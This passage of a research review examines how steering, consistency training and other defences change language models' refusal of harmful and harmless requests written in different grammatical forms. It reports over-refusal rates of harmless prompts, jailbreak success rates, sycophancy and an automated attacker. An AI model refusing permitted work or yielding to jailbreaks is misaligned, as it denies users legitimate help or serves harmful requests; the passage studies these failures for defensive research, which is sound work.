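Steering raised refusal without making it more selective. The gap in refusal rates between unsafe and safe prompts was 52 points before steering, 50 points with the feature at 10 and 28 points with it at 12. The instruction gave a gap of 51 points and left the benchmark scores almost unchanged. It also reduced harmful answers in long conversations from 55.9% to 29.4%, slightly more than the stronger steering, which reduced them to 32.6%.

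The loss of accuracy is harder to explain than the extra refusals. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals of benchmark questions, so over-refusal did not lower the scores. The SAE's imperfect reconstruction of the activations did not lower them either, because the researchers added the reconstruction error back before passing the activations to the next layer. Either the feature carries information that the model uses for other tasks, or a constant change of this size to the activations disrupts later layers regardless of what the feature represents. Phi-3 Mini is only one small model, but the imperative feature had a similar side effect in Gemma-2 2B, where turning it up also stopped the model from answering about half of the harmless prompts it had previously answered.

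### Steering only when a detector fires

Steering would do less damage if it left harmless prompts alone. In conditional activation steering, a classifier first examines the prompt, and the refusal direction is added only if the classifier flags it:

h′ = h + α g(h) r,

where g is 1 for a flagged prompt and 0 for any other.

*AlphaSteer* (2025) makes the steering depend on the prompt's activation h. It replaces the fixed vector with a trained matrix Δ, so that h′ = h + Δh, and constrains Δh to be close to zero for harmless prompts. Suppose the activations of harmless prompts all lie along (1, 0). A matrix that sends (1, 0) to zero and (0, 1) to the refusal direction r leaves the harmless activation (3, 0) unchanged but adds 2r to (3, 2). *AlphaSteer* reports that this method is more effective than earlier steering methods at making models refuse many kinds of jailbreak, and that it largely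 preserves their general abilities.

The constraint could help keep grammatical cues from affecting the steering. If the harmless training prompts include commands, questions and conditionals, the push that the matrix adds can't depend linearly on the directions along which those forms differ. If they include no conditionals, a harmless conditional could have a component that the constraint doesn't cover, and the method might push it towards refusal. Even with varied harmless prompts, the added push would leave the model's original dependence on form in place.

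Both methods shift the problem of separating content from form to the detector. Suppose a modest detector flags 70% of harmful and 30% of harmless JBB requests in every form, which matches the 70% accuracy of the centroid probe that Klerings and colleagues trained on commands. Assume too that the model refuses every flagged prompt and that the detector's errors are unrelated to the model's. If B is the model's usual refusal rate, the new rate is 0.7 + 0.3B for harmful requests and 0.3 + 0.7B for harmless ones. The usual rates below are those of Gemma-2 2B.

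| Requests | Command, before | Command, after | Conditional, before | Conditional, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused (%) | 100 | 100 | 76 | 93 |
| Harmless, refused (%) | 25 | 48 | 8 | 36 |

The difference between the forms shrinks from 24 points to 7 for harmful requests, but the model now refuses more than a third of the harmless conditionals. Some probes are better detectors and separate matched harmful and harmless English prompts almost perfectly. Others mainly detect phrasing, and using one of those to gate steering would make refusal depend on form in a new way.

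The gate also fails in practice. *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compared steering methods on six models and five categories of harm. With steering applied to every prompt, the models refused 39% to 92% of harmful prompts, but also 22% to 68% of harmless ones. Conditional steering was more selective in some settings and unreliable in others. With it, Gemma-2 9B refused 90.2% of hateful prompts, but also 20.4% of harmless ones. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the gate missed most sexual prompts, and the model refused only 9.8% of them.

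Kasliwal and colleagues propose a permanent change to the weights instead. They identify the parts of the network that contribute most to refusal, then train only those parts in two copies of the model, one to refuse a set of harmful prompts and the other to comply with them. They add the difference between the copies' weights to the original model. The edited models refused between 0.6% and 15.8% of harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, the highest and lowest refusal rates both came from Gemma-3 12B, which refused 92.8% of those in the hate category but only 14.2% of those in the health category. An edit for crime in Llama-3.1-8B changed its scores on MMLU and GSM8K by only about one point each, far less than the performance lost with the SAE feature in Phi-3 Mini. The comparison did not vary grammar, so it does not show whether the edited models treat a command and a conditional alike.

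### Training the model to be consistent

The approaches described so far all increase or decrease refusal. Consistency training instead trains a model to handle two versions of a prompt the same way. Irpan and colleagues began with a steering experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. They gave Gemma 2 2B questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and replaced the activations at every layer and prompt position with those from the same question without the suggestion. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing the activations at a single layer raised the figure only to 65%.

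This works only if someone has the clean version of the prompt, so the researchers trained models to produce the clean activations themselves. If x is the clean prompt, x̃ is the version with added text and h₀ is the activation in the model before training, the loss is the average of

‖h(x̃) − h₀(x)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. Matching all positions made training unstable. Their other method ignores activations and trains the model to give its own reply to x when it receives x̃. For refusal, the pairs were harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly and answered when a jailbreak surrounded them. The table shows percentages for three of the five models.

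| Model | Training | Harmful answers, ClearHarm | Harmful answers, WildguardTest | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 54.4 | 39.2 | 69.8 | 95.2 |
| | Activations | 16.9 | 21.9 | 69.8 | 93.3 |
| | Outputs | 2.1 | 16.8 | 67.4 | 92.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| | Activations | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
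| | Outputs | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| | Activations | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| | Outputs | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

Training on outputs prevented far more harmful answers than training on activations did in all three models. It also led Gemini to refuse a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, which resemble jailbreaks in style. Training on activations had a milder effect on harmless prompts. The XSTest figures come from only 86 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

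The two methods also changed the models in different ways. In a sycophancy experiment on Gemma 3 4B, training on outputs moved the activations for the two versions of a prompt further apart, even as the replies became more alike. A model can therefore respond consistently to two wordings that it represents differently. This supports a criterion based on refusals and the refusal signal over one that requires identical activations.

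*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to two more internal targets, the activations inside the MLPs and the attention scores. All three kinds of internal training shifted the residual stream in similar directions, while training on outputs shifted it in a different direction. The jailbreak results contradict the earlier ranking. Internal methods did best, and training Gemma 3 27B on outputs changed its rate of harmful answers on ClearHarm from 49% to 51%, whereas Irpan and colleagues had reduced the same model's rate from 76% to 11%. The two studies built their training and test prompts differently, so the benefit evidently depends on details that neither has isolated.

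Training a model to behave consistently can do harm if the target behavior is wrong. Gautam and colleagues also trained the model to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers, and its rate of harmful answers on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed where the training replies come from. In ordinary output training, the model copies replies that it wrote before training began. In their version, the model replies to the altered prompt x̃ as it currently would, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each word of that reply as if it had received the clean prompt x. For the word yₜ, the quantity to reduce is

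log π(yₜ | x̃, earlier words) − log π₀(yₜ | x, earlier words),

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the frozen copy. The model thus learns from the replies it actually tends to give.

On a fixed set of jailbreaks, both versions reduced harmful answers from between 32% and 38% to at most 4%. The researchers then trained an attacking model against each defended model. Against undefended models, the attacker succeeded on an average of 97% of requests. Against two Qwen3 models, it succeeded on about 12% and 4% of requests after ordinary output training, and on 0% and 1% after the new method. The paper's abstract gives a worse average for ordinary training than these detailed results, so the size of the new method's advantage is uncertain. The new method also preserved abilities better. Ordinary training on jailbreaks reduced gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to single-digit accuracy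 on three general benchmarks, while the new method kept much more of its ability.

These studies mostly add text around a request, whereas a change of grammar rewrites the request. "Explain how to prune a rose bush." and "If a gardener had a rose bush to prune, what would the steps be?" share no words at the end, so Irpan and colleagues' activation training could match activations only at the template markers that follow. This might be enough, because researchers usually measure the refusal signal at those markers, but matching the whole activation there could also remove differences that the reply depends on. A narrower loss would match only the refusal signal, (R(x) − R(x′))², for two forms x and x′ of one request. Training on outputs doesn't require shared words, so it can be used for changes of grammar without modification.

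Either method would need a reference form. Commands are the obvious choice for harmful requests, because Gemma-2 2B refused all 100 harmful commands. They are a poor choice for harmless requests, because the model refused 25 harmless commands but only 8 harmless conditionals. The training data would therefore need labels for harm, and the model would learn to respond consistently across forms and to separate harmful from harmless requests more accurately at the same time.

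### Existing defences tested across grammar

Klerings and colleagues tested two existing defences on their eight grammatical forms. One of them, deep alignment, trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply, so the training signal extends beyond the first few words, where refusals normally start. This gave the researchers reason to hope that refusal would also depend less on surface cues such as grammar, but the gap between forms in Gemma-2 9B fell only from 25 points to 19. Training refusal over more of the reply evidently does little to change which prompts trigger it.

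Circuit breakers act directly on the representation of harm. Training pushes the activations for harmful material away from their original direction, so the model produces incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. If models represent harm the same way in all eight grammatical forms, the defence should work equally well in each. In Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, harmful commands reliably set off the circuit breakers, but the other forms mostly produced an ordinary refusal.

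An ordinary refusal is still a safe outcome, so this result is less of a failure than the one for deep alignment. But it shows that a defence aimed at the harm representation can respond differently depending on grammatical form. Both models also refused more of the harmless JBB requests. Klerings and colleagues give no rates by form for circuit breakers, so it is hard to tell how much of the original gap remained.

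Retraining on safety data in mixed grammatical forms had a much larger effect on conditionals than these other interventions, although it made commands less safe. It was also the only one designed to address grammar.

### A test of success

A convincing test would present every harmful and every harmless request in all the grammatical forms. Three numbers summarise the outcome. Two are spreads, the difference between the highest and lowest refusal rates across the forms, calculated separately for harmful and harmless requests. The third is separation, the average refusal rate for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. The first row below comes from the greedy-decoding counts for Gemma-2 2B, and the rest are hypothetical.

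| Model | Spread, harmful | Spread, harmless | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B without steering | 24 | 22 | 71 |
| Refuses every prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treats every form as it now treats commands | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Refuses all harmful requests and no harmless ones | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Steering would succeed if it brought both spreads close to zero without lowering the separation. A small spread alone is easy to achieve, as the second row shows. The harmless requests have to resemble the harmful ones in topic and vocabulary, because otherwise a model could separate the two by a few alarming words.

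Researchers should test the intervention on grammatical forms they did not use to build it. For example, they can compute a direction from commands and present-tense questions, then test it on conditionals and noun phrases. If the intervention works only on the forms used to build it, it has corrected refusal for those forms without making refusal depend on content alone. The test requests should also be new, and people should write some of them.

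Random directions are a necessary control, and each should be tuned separately for the best strength, which the random features in the imperative experiment were not. Comparing against the plain refusal direction at matched strength would show whether a supposed correction for grammar does more than raise refusal. Another useful comparison would be a written safety instruction, which had much smaller side effects than steering in Phi-3 Mini.

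The researchers should also run general benchmarks with steering switched on, and check that the steered model still processes grammar correctly. It should be able to identify whether a sentence is a question, and to answer a question about the history of bread with historical information rather than a recipe.

The number of requests matters more here than in most studies of refusal, because the aim is to show that there is no difference between forms. Suppose the model's decision differs between two grammatical forms for 10% of requests, with equal numbers changing in each direction. The standard error of the difference between the two refusal rates is then √(0.1/n) for n requests. With the 100 harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors, the 95% interval is about 6 percentage points either way, so a measured difference of zero would be compatible with a real difference of about 6 points. With 1,000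 requests, the interval narrows to about 2 points either way.
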